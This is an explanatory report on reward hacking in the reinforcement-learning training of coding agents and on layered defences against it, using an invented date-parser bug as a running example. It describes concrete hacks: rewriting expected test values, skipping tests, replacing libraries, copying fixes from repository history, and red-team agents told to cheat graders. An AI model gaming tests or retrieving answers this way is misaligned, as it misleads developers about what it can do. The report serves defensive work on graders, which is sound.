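# Layered defences against reward hacking in the training of AI agents

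## How an agent in training can score well without doing the task

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages, and chooses each next step based on the results. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means earning the score without completing the task as intended. Because a hack and a legitimate solution earn the same reward, training makes both more likely.

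For a post that the research institute Epoch AI published in early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier labs, newer AI labs and startups that sell training environments. The interviewees consistently named robustness to reward hacking as the most important quality criterion for an environment, even though models had become better at not hacking over the previous year. These are the opinions of a small group that includes vendors, and they don't measure how often hacks happen.

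### The training loop

This invented example is used throughout. A software library turns text such as "03/04/2026" into a calendar date, and it has a setting for countries that write the day first. A user reports that the library ignores this setting whenever the text also contains a time, so "03/04/2026 14:30" comes back as 4 March instead of 3 April. A coding agent has to fix the bug and can read the three unit tests that cover it. A unit test is a short program that calls the code with a known input and compares the result with the correct answer.

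Training on this task goes through six steps, which match the general loop that Barber and Denain describe:

1. Task: a developer writes the instruction (here, the bug report) and pairs it with a grader.
2. Environment: the developer sets up what the agent can work with, in this case a copy of the library's repository (its files and the history of their changes) and a command line.
3. Run: the agent reads code, edits it, tries things out and submits. The full record of this is the trace.
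4. Grader: a program runs the unit tests on the files that the agent left behind.
5. Reward: the run gets 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
6. Weight update: the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actions in high-scoring runs become more probable.

The loop then repeats with the slightly changed model. The sixth step doesn't use the bug report directly, so what the developer meant by "fix the bug" affects the weights only through the 1 or the 0.

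### How a single hacked pass gets reinforced

Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each run with the others in its group. A run's advantage, the number that says how strongly to encourage or discourage it, is

advantage = (reward of the run − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

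Suppose the agent attempts the date task eight times. Seven runs work honestly on the parser and fail. The eighth passes by changing the expected answers in the test file. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the hacked run gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest run gets −0.38. The table shows this case and three others. The groups of runs are assumed, and the advantages are this report's own calculations from the formula.

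| Eight runs on one task | Mean reward | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 honest failures | 0 | no signal | no signal |
| 7 honest failures, 1 hack | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 6 honest failures, 1 honest pass, 1 hack | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 honest failures, 4 honest passes, 1 hack | 0.625 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

When all eight runs fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the task. If one run instead passes by hacking, the hack is the only behaviour that training reinforces. GRPO in this form also gives every token in a run the same advantage, so an honest run that nearly found the bug is penalised as much as one that did nothing useful.

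A hack also reduces the credit for honest work in the same group. With one honest pass and one hack, the honest pass gets an advantage of +1.73, but it would have got +2.65 if the grader had rejected the hack. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) treats this as a structural weakness of the method, because one unsupported reward shifts the group's baseline and therefore the advantages of all the other runs.

The effect is largest on hard tasks, which are the ones developers want. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that the hardest prompts, where only a few attempts succeed, can provide a strong training signal. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 runs. In a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, a lone pass gets an advantage of about +7.9 (own arithmetic). If that pass is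 a hack, the task still meets the one-success minimum and looks hard but feasible.

Variants of the algorithm don't remove the problem. The coding-agent training in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) skips the division by the standard deviation, which changes the figures for one hack among eight runs to +0.875 and −0.125, still a ratio of seven to one. It also keeps only groups that contain both passes and failures, so it discards a group of eight honest failures but keeps a group of seven honest failures and one undetected hack. The training first sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero, but this requires a person or a system to confirm them.

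One update moves the model only a little, since GRPO limits the size of each change and penalises drift from a reference model. What matters is whether the hacks accumulate. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed this for a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of attempts that pass and q the share of those passes that are wrong. The average reward is simply p, while the share of correct attempts is p(1 − q). Reward can therefore rise while correctness falls, and this happens whenever

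p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p),

that is, when passes turn into wrong passes faster than new passes make up for it. Their analysis also contains a feedback loop, because wrong passes pull on the weights in proportion to their share of all passes. The loop isn't bound to win: if the changes that turn failures into correct answers also steer the model away from wrong passes, the wrong share can shrink. When they trained a language model against an imperfect grader, though, its reward rose while its correctness fell. A developer watching only the reward would have thought that the training was going well.

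### What counts as reward hacking

The usual formal definition of a hackable reward comes from Skalse and colleagues, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates it. It compares the reward used in training with the true reward that the developer cares about. The pair is hackable if one behaviour the model could learn scores higher on the training reward, but lower on the true reward, than another it could learn. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every imperfect reward is hackable in this sense. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a plainer definition for a single task, in which a grader is hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying the instruction.

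An agent that runs out of time, submits in the wrong format or misunderstands the parser scores 0, which is an ordinary failure rather than a hack. The detectors in *FrogNano* (2026), a project that trained a small coding agent, separate such failures from hacks. A cheating attempt that earns nothing is not a completed hack either, though it is worth knowing about.

An accidental false pass is harder to separate from a hack. Suppose the agent makes an honest attempt to repair the parser and fixes times written as "14:30" but overlooks "2:30 pm". If all three tests use the 24-hour clock, the run passes with the bug only half fixed. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) calls a false pass a hack only if the agent actively exploited something, and treats one that arises passively from a gap in the tests as ordinary. Moya and colleagues call every accepted wrong answer a hack. They are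 right as far as the weight update is concerned, since both kinds of pass earn a 1, but the distinction matters when repairing the tests. A fourth test that includes "2:30 pm" would catch the honest oversight, but an agent that has learned to write code for the tests it can read may write code for that one too.

An agent can exploit a gap without intending to cheat. The *Background* page on cheating in evaluations from NIST, the US standards agency, judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking the rules. Researchers still differ on which actions they count as hacks. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files, even if the submitted code is correct, but doesn't count reading them. *FrogNano* counts weakening an existing test, but treats some other test changes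 as usually legitimate. Hack rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### Where a hack can enter

At CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, sort cheating into two classes: solution contamination, where the agent gets at information that gives the answer away, and grader gaming, where it exploits the scoring. It helps to divide grader gaming again, into exploiting a weak check and tampering with the grader, because they need different repairs. The date-parsing agent could pass in any of these ways:

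| Entry point | What the agent does | State of the parser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | Copies the fix from a later change in the repository's history | Correct, but copied |
| Leaked answer | Finds the fix online or in a newer release of the library | Correct, but copied |
| Leaked answer | Opens a reference solution that the developer left in the environment | Correct, but copied |
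| Weak check | Returns the right date for the three tested strings only | Wrong for other strings |
| Weak check | Puts the day first whenever there is a time, whatever the setting, because all three tests have the setting on | Wrong for month-first users |
| Tampering | Changes the expected dates in the test file | Bug untouched |
| Tampering | Makes the test program skip tests or report success | Bug untouched |
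| Tampering | Replaces a component that the tests rely on | Bug untouched |

An agent that finds a leaked answer can submit correct code without doing the debugging, so training reinforces looking things up. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes OpenAI's o3 model fetching newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. Cutting off the internet only partly helps, since agents on another benchmark found an answer accidentally left in a configuration file. The same thing happens in training, where *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports agents obtaining the reference source code directly. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from repository histories and disabled the network for tasks that didn't need it, but runs that retrieved a ready-made solution still made up 4.3% of the total. Of these, 72% passed, against 60% of all runs, so optimisation favours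 retrieval.

The closest real parallel to the running example comes from weak checks. The Qwen Team describes an agent working on carbon, a date library, that noticed which configuration the visible tests used and wrote its code to fit. The same weakness exists outside bug-fixing. One of CAISI's security benchmarks required the agent to exploit a specific vulnerability, but for some tasks the grader checked only whether the target server had stopped responding, so some agents just overloaded the server. CAISI attributed at least 4.8% of the logs on that benchmark to successes of this sort, compared with 0.1–0.3% for each kind of cheating it reported on two others. These figures are lower bounds from evaluations, where the model's weights don't change, whereas during training even a rare success can become more common.

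*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) estimates how many patches in a set of training data passed their tests but were wrong. Rajan executed 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, taken from runs that had been selected for passing their tests and used to train an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case that the bug report describes. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering. A language model reviewed them, with no human labelling, and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes, or between 6.4% and 10.5% depending on which reviews had to agree. Some of the wrong fixes are clear hacks, such as a patch with a special case for the exact path that the test checks, but others could well be honest oversights. The 6.9% is therefore an estimate of false passes, and the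 share of hacks must be lower.

An agent can tamper with grading only if it can reach the grader or something the grader depends on. Typical cases, according to Zeng and colleagues, are deleting failing tests and altering the grader's code while it runs. They prevent both by moving grading into a separate workspace. A simpler precaution was enough on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, where CAISI saw several models edit the tests. The scoring system restored the original files before grading, so none of the edits worked.

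### What each layer of defence contributes

No single check covers every case in the table, because each examines different evidence. An end-state check examines the result, and if it runs on clean copies of the tests, an agent gains nothing by changing the expected dates. Held-out tests and tasks add unseen cases, so a parser that handles only the three visible strings fails on a fourth. Trace inspection examines the process and can reveal that a fix was copied from the repository's history, which the finished code doesn't show. Human review adds judgement about what the user wanted, such as whether a parser that now ignores the setting is acceptable. Attacking the grader before training helps with all of these checks by finding holes before they can affect the model's weights. According to the Qwen Team, tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool but cover only a small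 part of the intent; language models used as judges cover more of it, but a stronger agent can exploit them; and expert review is faithful and robust but doesn't scale.

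## Writing a check of the end state

A developer normally writes the end-state check before the other layers, because it sets the reward and the later layers exist largely to find its mistakes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, classes this kind of check as a code-based grader. Code-based graders can reject a valid answer that comes in an unexpected form. The guide also describes model-based graders, in which a language model scores a run against written criteria, and human graders. A model's verdicts vary from call to call, so developers have to calibrate them against human judgement. Anthropic recommends code-based graders where possible, model-based graders where the task needs them, and human graders sparingly, for validation.

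### What must be true, and what must not have changed

The check should read the state of the environment and ignore the agent's description of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may finish with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) follows this rule and never counts the agent's account as evidence. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) supports the rule with runs in which the agent appeared to refuse a harmful request but had already altered records, so a grader reading the trace would have scored the run as safe. This was uncommon in two models that the study used to confirm its findings, occurring in 1 of 4 damaging runs for one model and none of 12 for the other.

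The developer also has to specify what the agent must leave alone. The graders in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) check only that the requested state exists, so an agent that also creates a second record, or writes to something outside the task, still gets full marks. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, three models caused 20 cases of damage on a task about a change request. In 18 of them, the agent left the request's status alone and edited something else, such as the description or the closing notes. The benchmark's grader scored all 18 runs as successes because it checked only the fields named in the goal.

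*Agent-Diff* (2026) offers a compact way to write both parts of the specification. The grader compares the database before the run with the database after it, and lists every row that the run added, deleted or updated. Call this list ΔS. The developer writes a set of assertions, A, each of which gives a table, a type of change, the values the row must have and the number of such rows. A second set, F, contains fields to ignore, such as "last updated" timestamps. A run gets full marks if

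every assertion in A holds on ΔS, and ΔS contains no change outside A and F.

For the flight, A could require exactly one new reservation with the right passenger, date and flight number. A duplicate reservation or an altered home address then brings the score to zero, even if the agent also made the correct booking. A run that satisfies only some of the assertions and changes nothing else gets partial credit.

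A simpler method is to save one correct final database and compare every run with it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business tasks and detects missing updates, duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. The method suits tasks with a single correct result, but assertions are easier to adapt when several results are acceptable, such as when a customer would accept either of two flights.

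The comparison also has to cover more than the data. The one in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* includes access rights, settings and retention rules, since an agent could leave every row intact and still give itself a new privilege. Even a complete comparison of start and end can miss what happened in between. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a grader should check whether the user had authorised every change along the way. If an agent emails the wrong customer and then deletes the message from the outbox, the mailbox looks untouched. To catch this, the developer can have the environment keep a permanent log of sent messages, which the check reads as part of the end state.

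For coding tasks, tests play both roles. SWE-bench, from which SWE-bench Verified comes, has one set of tests that fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed, and another set that pass both before and after the fix. A submission has to pass all of them. In the date-parsing task, the requirements could look like this:

| Case | Required result | Role of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Day-first setting, 24-hour time | Day first | Fails before the fix, passes after |
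| Day-first setting, time with "am" or "pm" | Day first | Fails before the fix, passes after |
| Month-first setting, any time | Month first | Passes before and after |
| Either setting, no time | As before | Passes before and after |
| Rest of the library | As before | Existing tests still pass |

The three tests that the agent can read cover only the first row.

### Trying the check on known answers

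Before any agent attempts the task, the developer should run the check on the starting state, where it should fail, and on a reference solution, where it should pass. The pipeline in *The Verification Horizon* does this automatically. It takes a past code change from GitHub, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the code to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the restored code and pass once the pipeline applies the fix. If they don't, a language-model agent tries to repair the grader.

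A developer who doesn't run the check on the starting state may miss that it passes an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. In some tasks the right action is to refuse a refund, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one, and doing nothing passes. A developer can also require the agent's reply to contain certain information, but an agent that simply printed all the data scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. A better check for the refusal tasks would require a clear refusal with the correct reason, and would probably need a model-based grader to read it.

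Running a check on the reference solution and the starting state tests it on only one good answer and one bad one, so it helps to add more of each. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* injected known damage into every database system it used and required the comparison to detect it before the experiment began. For the date parser, a developer could write one fix that handles only the three visible strings and another that puts the day first regardless of the setting, then confirm that the check rejects both. A colleague could also fix the bug without seeing the reference solution, to find out whether the check accepts a different approach.

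Anthropic says that when current frontier models never pass a task in many runs, the task is usually broken. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would keep such a task only if another person had solved it blind. Grading mistakes can also hide a lot of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other problems and gave the model a less restrictive set-up. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gain came from grading alone.

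### Grading in a separate sandbox

Separated grading keeps the tests, and the programs that run them, out of the agent's reach. Zeng and colleagues set it up as follows:

1. Run the reference solution in a throwaway copy of the environment and note which files it changes.
2. Turn these into a list of outputs, add any files that the tests refer to, and leave out temporary files and installed packages.
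3. Build a second sandbox from the original, unmodified environment and put the tests there.
4. When the agent finishes, copy only the listed files into this sandbox.
5. Run the tests there and take the reward from the result.
6. Confirm that an agent with access to the reference solution can still pass.

The protection depends on which files are on the list. Zeng and colleagues start with a generous list, which usually includes the whole working directory, to avoid rejecting honest work. On a task about the astronomy library Astropy, this meant that the agent's own versions of the tests were copied into the fresh sandbox and replaced the real ones. Limiting the list to the implementation file prevented this. A list can also be too short. In a task about building an image classifier, their system narrowed the list and all 11 saved solutions still passed. A fresh attempt then produced a legitimate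 program that failed in the grading sandbox because it needed one more file, which was no longer on the list. Restoring that file solved the problem.

The developer of the date task faces the same choice. Copying the entire repository would include the agent's test files and settings, but copying only the parser file would break a legitimate fix that puts some of its code in a new file. A reasonable compromise is to copy the library's source folder and take everything else, including tests and settings, from the original repository.

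No list can make separation complete, because the grader usually has to run the submitted code. When a test program loads the agent's parser, the parser runs in the same process and may be able to interfere with the test. On the Astropy task, later attacks altered functions that the tests relied on. A developer can reduce this risk by running the parser as a separate process with few permissions and comparing its output from outside. For KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, Zeng and colleagues also had to move the timing out of the process that runs the submitted code. In their tests, separation alone blocked most attacks based on published exploits, but attackers who could read the grader's code still usually succeeded.

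### Closing off the answers

Separated grading protects the tests but doesn't stop the agent from looking up the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Jain works at Cursor, which makes coding tools and its own coding model. Jain used a language model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, and it classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the repository's history in 9%.

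Jain then closed both routes. Before each run, the set-up replaces the repository's history with a single starting version, and it restores the original history only for grading. It also blocks network access except to an approved list of package registries, the servers from which programs download libraries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point.

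If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, that is about 55 of every 100 tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points (own arithmetic). The agent therefore seems able to pass most of those tasks without looking anything up. This is mildly reassuring for an evaluation but a problem for training, because the reward would teach a model to look up answers it could have worked out. One limit of the study is that the repositories Jain used predated SWE-bench's own removal of later history. Another is that the size of the drop depends on the instructions, since telling the model to keep working without stopping led to more hacking attempts. In the study's favour, Cursor published the result even though its own model did worst.

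Deleting the whole history also removes information that an honest programmer would use, such as the reason for an earlier design decision. The Qwen Team's method of removing only later changes keeps this information, but the developer must find every place where those changes remain, including installed software. Jain describes a task about the command-line tool jq in which the environment contained a version of jq from after the fix. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, concluded that somebody had already fixed it, and went looking for the answer. In the date task, an open package registry could supply a newer release of the library with the fix. A copy of the registry frozen at the date of the bug report would prevent this.

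Some tests need a network connection and fail when it is cut off. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, and the need for a connection is one of the typical reasons.

The developer also has to keep answers out of the agent's local files. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated email, calendars and documents, runs the agent as a user without permission to open the task files. Each run also needs a clean copy of the environment. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the history left by earlier attempts. This could be particularly harmful in training, since a single success in a group of runs could leak to the others.

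### Leaks that remain

A developer can't remove what a model already remembers. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark's tasks for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the published examples. The effect also appeared in ordinary runs, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

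No sandbox prevents this, because the leak is in the model's weights. Newly written private tasks avoid it for a while, but experts have to write them, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said they usually cost $200–2,000 each.

Another kind of leak depends on what the agent chooses to do. If a task needs the internet, the developer has to allow some searching, and the agent may then find the solution in a place that nobody thought of. *The Verification Horizon* calls this policy-dependent shortcut access ("policy" means the model in training) and concludes that preparing the environment can't eliminate it. The team's data give this some support. In already sealed environments, 60% of all runs passed, compared with 41% of runs that tampered with the test program or its settings and 47% of runs that altered the tests themselves. Runs that looked for an external fix passed slightly more often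 than average, at 62%. The team takes these results as a sign that sealing had reduced the advantage of the known leaks. That is plausible, but agents may also tamper mainly when they are stuck, which would lower those pass rates anyway. For the leaks that remained, the team added a monitor that reads the traces during training.

Letting an agent read the tests shows it what its code must pass. The Qwen Team found code fitted to the visible tests in 30% of runs. A developer who leaves the three date tests readable, perhaps because real programmers would have them too, should assume that some runs will produce code written for those tests, and should use different tests for the reward.

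### Tests that don't match the instruction

A grader can be secure and still measure the wrong thing. Many coding tasks come from old changes on GitHub, with tests written to check one particular fix and a description meant for colleagues who already knew the background. *The Verification Horizon* gives several examples. One task consists of the words "do-while loop", but its tests also require support for other operators. Another refers the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. A third asks for a fix to an import error but tests unrelated physics calculations, and a fourth requires a message with a spelling mistake. All four could pass the basic trial described above, because their tests could still fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix.

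To find such tasks, the Qwen Team built a quality judge, a language-model agent that receives the description, the environment, the tests and sometimes the reference fix. It can open files and run commands, and typically takes 24 to 37 turns per task. It gives separate verdicts on whether the instruction is clear enough to attempt the task and whether the tests match the instruction. The team compared these verdicts with human labels. Precision is the share of judge-approved tasks that people also approved, and recall is the share of human-approved tasks that the judge also approved. These definitions assume that a "positive" is a good task, as the names of the two measures suggest.

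| Version of the judge | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Tests match instruction: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, three votes | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| With worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| With examples and the reference fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

The judge recognises clear instructions well, but checking that the tests match the instructions is harder because it has to work out what the tests cover. The percentages in the last row are consistent with a human-labelled set in which the judge approved 41 of 47 matching tasks and also approved 13 that didn't match (own arithmetic). About a quarter of the tasks it approves on this measure would therefore be faulty, though the test set is small. The judge can reduce the number of bad tasks, but it can't certify that an individual task is sound.

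The team also found that tasks no run solved were judged faulty much more often, while tasks with high solve rates were mostly judged good. This supports Anthropic's advice to distrust a pass rate of zero. It also means that a developer who selects for difficulty will tend to collect broken tasks. A model the team trained on the filtered tasks did better on two coding benchmarks than one trained without the filter, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

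OpenAI's two audits show that the problem also affects benchmarks that many researchers had relied on. The first, published in February 2026, covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem that they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

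- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution with another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.
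- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit selected tasks that were hard for a strong model. The audit found faults in 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of all 500 even if the other 362 have none (own arithmetic). Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only roughly 5–10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. It noted that the result depends on how strictly the reviewer judges, which probably explains part of the gap. The faults remained even though three experts had reviewed every task during the original selection.

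OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for every task and flagged 286. Investigator agents examined these more closely and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). The faults include overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions and tests that cover too little. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they exclude any faults the filter missed.

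Models nevertheless passed up to 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks are broken, then at least 8% to 14% of all tasks were broken and passed anyway (own arithmetic). Low test coverage explains some of these passes, because it lets an incomplete fix pass. Passing a test that demands an unstated detail takes a lucky guess, familiarity with the project's conventions, or knowledge of the original solution. A high score on faulty tests can therefore be a sign of leaked answers.

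### Strict and lenient checks

Making a check stricter can reduce false passes but add false fails. Strictness protects against hacks only if the check is strict about the right things. Rejecting unrelated changes to a customer's records enforces something the user would want, while requiring a certain function name rejects good work for no benefit. Rules about the order of an agent's actions often reject good work too. Anthropic advises grading the result instead, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the developer didn't expect. Opus 4.5 was marked as failing one flight-booking task even though it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result.

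A useful test is whether two experts who read only the instruction would agree that the submission should fail. Anthropic suggests this standard for the whole task. When the bug report says that the setting has no effect "whenever the text also contains a time", both experts would expect a fix to handle "2:30 pm", but they would have no opinion about the name of a helper function.

The table shows three checks for the date task. The weak check runs the three visible tests in the agent's workspace. The better check copies the library's source folder into a fresh sandbox and runs tests there for all the cases listed earlier. The over-strict check adds a test that looks for a helper function by the name the library's maintainers gave it. The example assumes that only the maintainers' fix uses this name.

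| What the agent submits | Weak check | Better check | Over-strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged code | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Correct fix, organised differently from the maintainers' | Pass | Pass | **False fail** |
| Right dates for the three visible strings only | **False pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Day first whenever there is a time | **False pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Honest fix that overlooks "2:30 pm" | **False pass** | Fail | Fail |
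| Bug untouched, expected dates changed | **False pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Fix that breaks when the text includes a time zone | **False pass** | **False pass** | Fail, but only because of the name |
| Maintainers' fix, copied from a later change | Pass, though copied | Pass, though copied | Pass, though copied |

The better check still doesn't cover time zones. A developer could add a test for them, but some inputs will always be untested. The copied fix also passes, so the developer still has to block access to the history or read the traces.

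The unnecessary test in the over-strict check can make copying the maintainers' fix the only behaviour that training reinforces. Suppose that eight runs attempt the task: five fail, two fix the bug honestly, and one copies the maintainers' fix. Under the better check, all three fixes pass and each gets an advantage of +1.29. Under the over-strict check, only the copied fix passes. It gets +2.65, while the two honest fixes get −0.38, the same as the failures (own arithmetic).

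METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that the instructions for some tasks in one of its own benchmarks were to reach a certain score, but agents had to exceed it to pass. According to Anthropic, this penalised models that followed the instruction, while models that ignored the stated goal got better results. In training, such a task would reward agents for ignoring instructions.

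Developers need to measure false passes and false fails separately. A developer can keep submissions with known verdicts, including several correct fixes that look different, and run the check on all of them whenever the check changes. If a new test blocks a hack but also rejects a correct fix, the developer should rewrite the test before the next training run.

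## Attacking the grader before training and repairing it

Handwritten wrong answers test a grader only against hacks that the developer can imagine. The developer can search more widely by telling a model to earn the reward without doing the task, and can then study each success and repair the grader. If the developer does this before training, the hacks it uncovers can't affect the agent's weights.

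### How many graders can be hacked

Zeng and colleagues audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. They gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with an added instruction to pass the grader by a shortcut, but didn't let the models read the grader's code. A language model then judged whether each passing run was a hack, since an agent told to cheat may still solve the task honestly. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which published a dataset from these attacks, reports that 1,027 of Opus 4.6's 2,146 passes were honest solutions, compared with 38 of 1,533 for Gemini.

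The judge classed 3,632 of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks. According to Zeng and colleagues, these hacks came from 409 tasks, or 22% of the total. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, 47 of 89 tasks were hackable.

These counts are uncertain. Bercovich and colleagues confirmed 331 hackable tasks from the same 3,632 hacks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 323, including only 13 from Terminal Bench 2.0. The three teams have members in common. The papers that give 323 and 409 agree on 238 tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, so they differ only on the Terminal Bench family. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the difference. A cautious estimate is that 17–22% of the 1,860 tasks were hackable (own arithmetic). *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes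 that a later release, Terminal Bench 2.1, revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review.

The audit measures whether a model can hack a task when told to, not how often an ordinary agent would. It can also miss hacks, so a task that passes the audit may still have a weak grader.

Bercovich and colleagues sorted the hacks into eleven classes, seven of which are shown in the table. A hack can belong to several classes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The percentages and the last column were added for this report.

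| Class of hack | Hacks | Share of 3,632 | Entry point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests with no real logic behind it | 2,243 | 62% | Weak check |
| Makes up the expected output | 1,071 | 29% | Weak check |
| Follows the wording of the task but not its intent | 849 | 23% | Weak check |
| Reads the grader's code or an answer key | 529 | 15% | Leaked answer |
| Replaces system programs or libraries | 428 | 12% | Tampering |
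| Alters data that the grader shares with the agent | 322 | 9% | Tampering |
| Falsifies timers, counters or scores | 236 | 6% | Tampering |

Blocking one hack often leaves others open. In one SETA task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Attackers passed the grader by faking the software packages, the running process or the tool that reports the resolutions.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, got much more alarming results by attacking the scoring systems that whole benchmarks share. Buntz (2026) reports on the first audit, from April 2026, in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. The team's attack agent scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. It scored about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software.

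The same group then automated the search in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), giving a coding agent the code of ten benchmarks. The agent mapped where the scoring system handles anything that a tested agent can influence, looked for eight known types of flaw, then built and ran an attack. Each attack had to go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a tested agent. The attacks achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The team recorded 219 flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark.

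The Berkeley audit's figure for Terminal Bench is close to 100%, while the highest figure from the audit by Bercovich and colleagues is 53%. The two audits measured different things. In the Berkeley audit, the attacker could read the scoring code, and a single flaw in shared code exposes every task at once. Bercovich and colleagues collected hacks specific to individual tasks, from attackers who couldn't see the grader. A developer has to deal with both kinds of attack, but fixing the shared code first makes sense because one repair there protects every task.

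### The attack-and-repair loop

The loop that Zeng and colleagues built uses several language-model agents in turn. It works as follows:

1. **Prepare.** Move grading into a separate sandbox, as the previous section described, and collect solutions that are known to be legitimate.
2. **Attack.** An attacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It can read the grader's code and the list of files that the sandbox will receive, but can't edit them. It gets three attempts per round and can learn from its failures.
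3. **Judge.** If an attempt earns the reward, another model decides whether it was a hack or an honest solution.
4. **Repair.** A fixer receives the hack, the grader and examples of legitimate solutions. It can change the tests, the agent's environment or the list of files, but not the task's instruction.
5. **Validate.** The repair must pass three gates. If it fails, the fixer gets the reason and can try again a limited number of times.
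6. **Repeat.** The next attack targets the repaired version. The loop stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if the attacker runs out of successful ideas.

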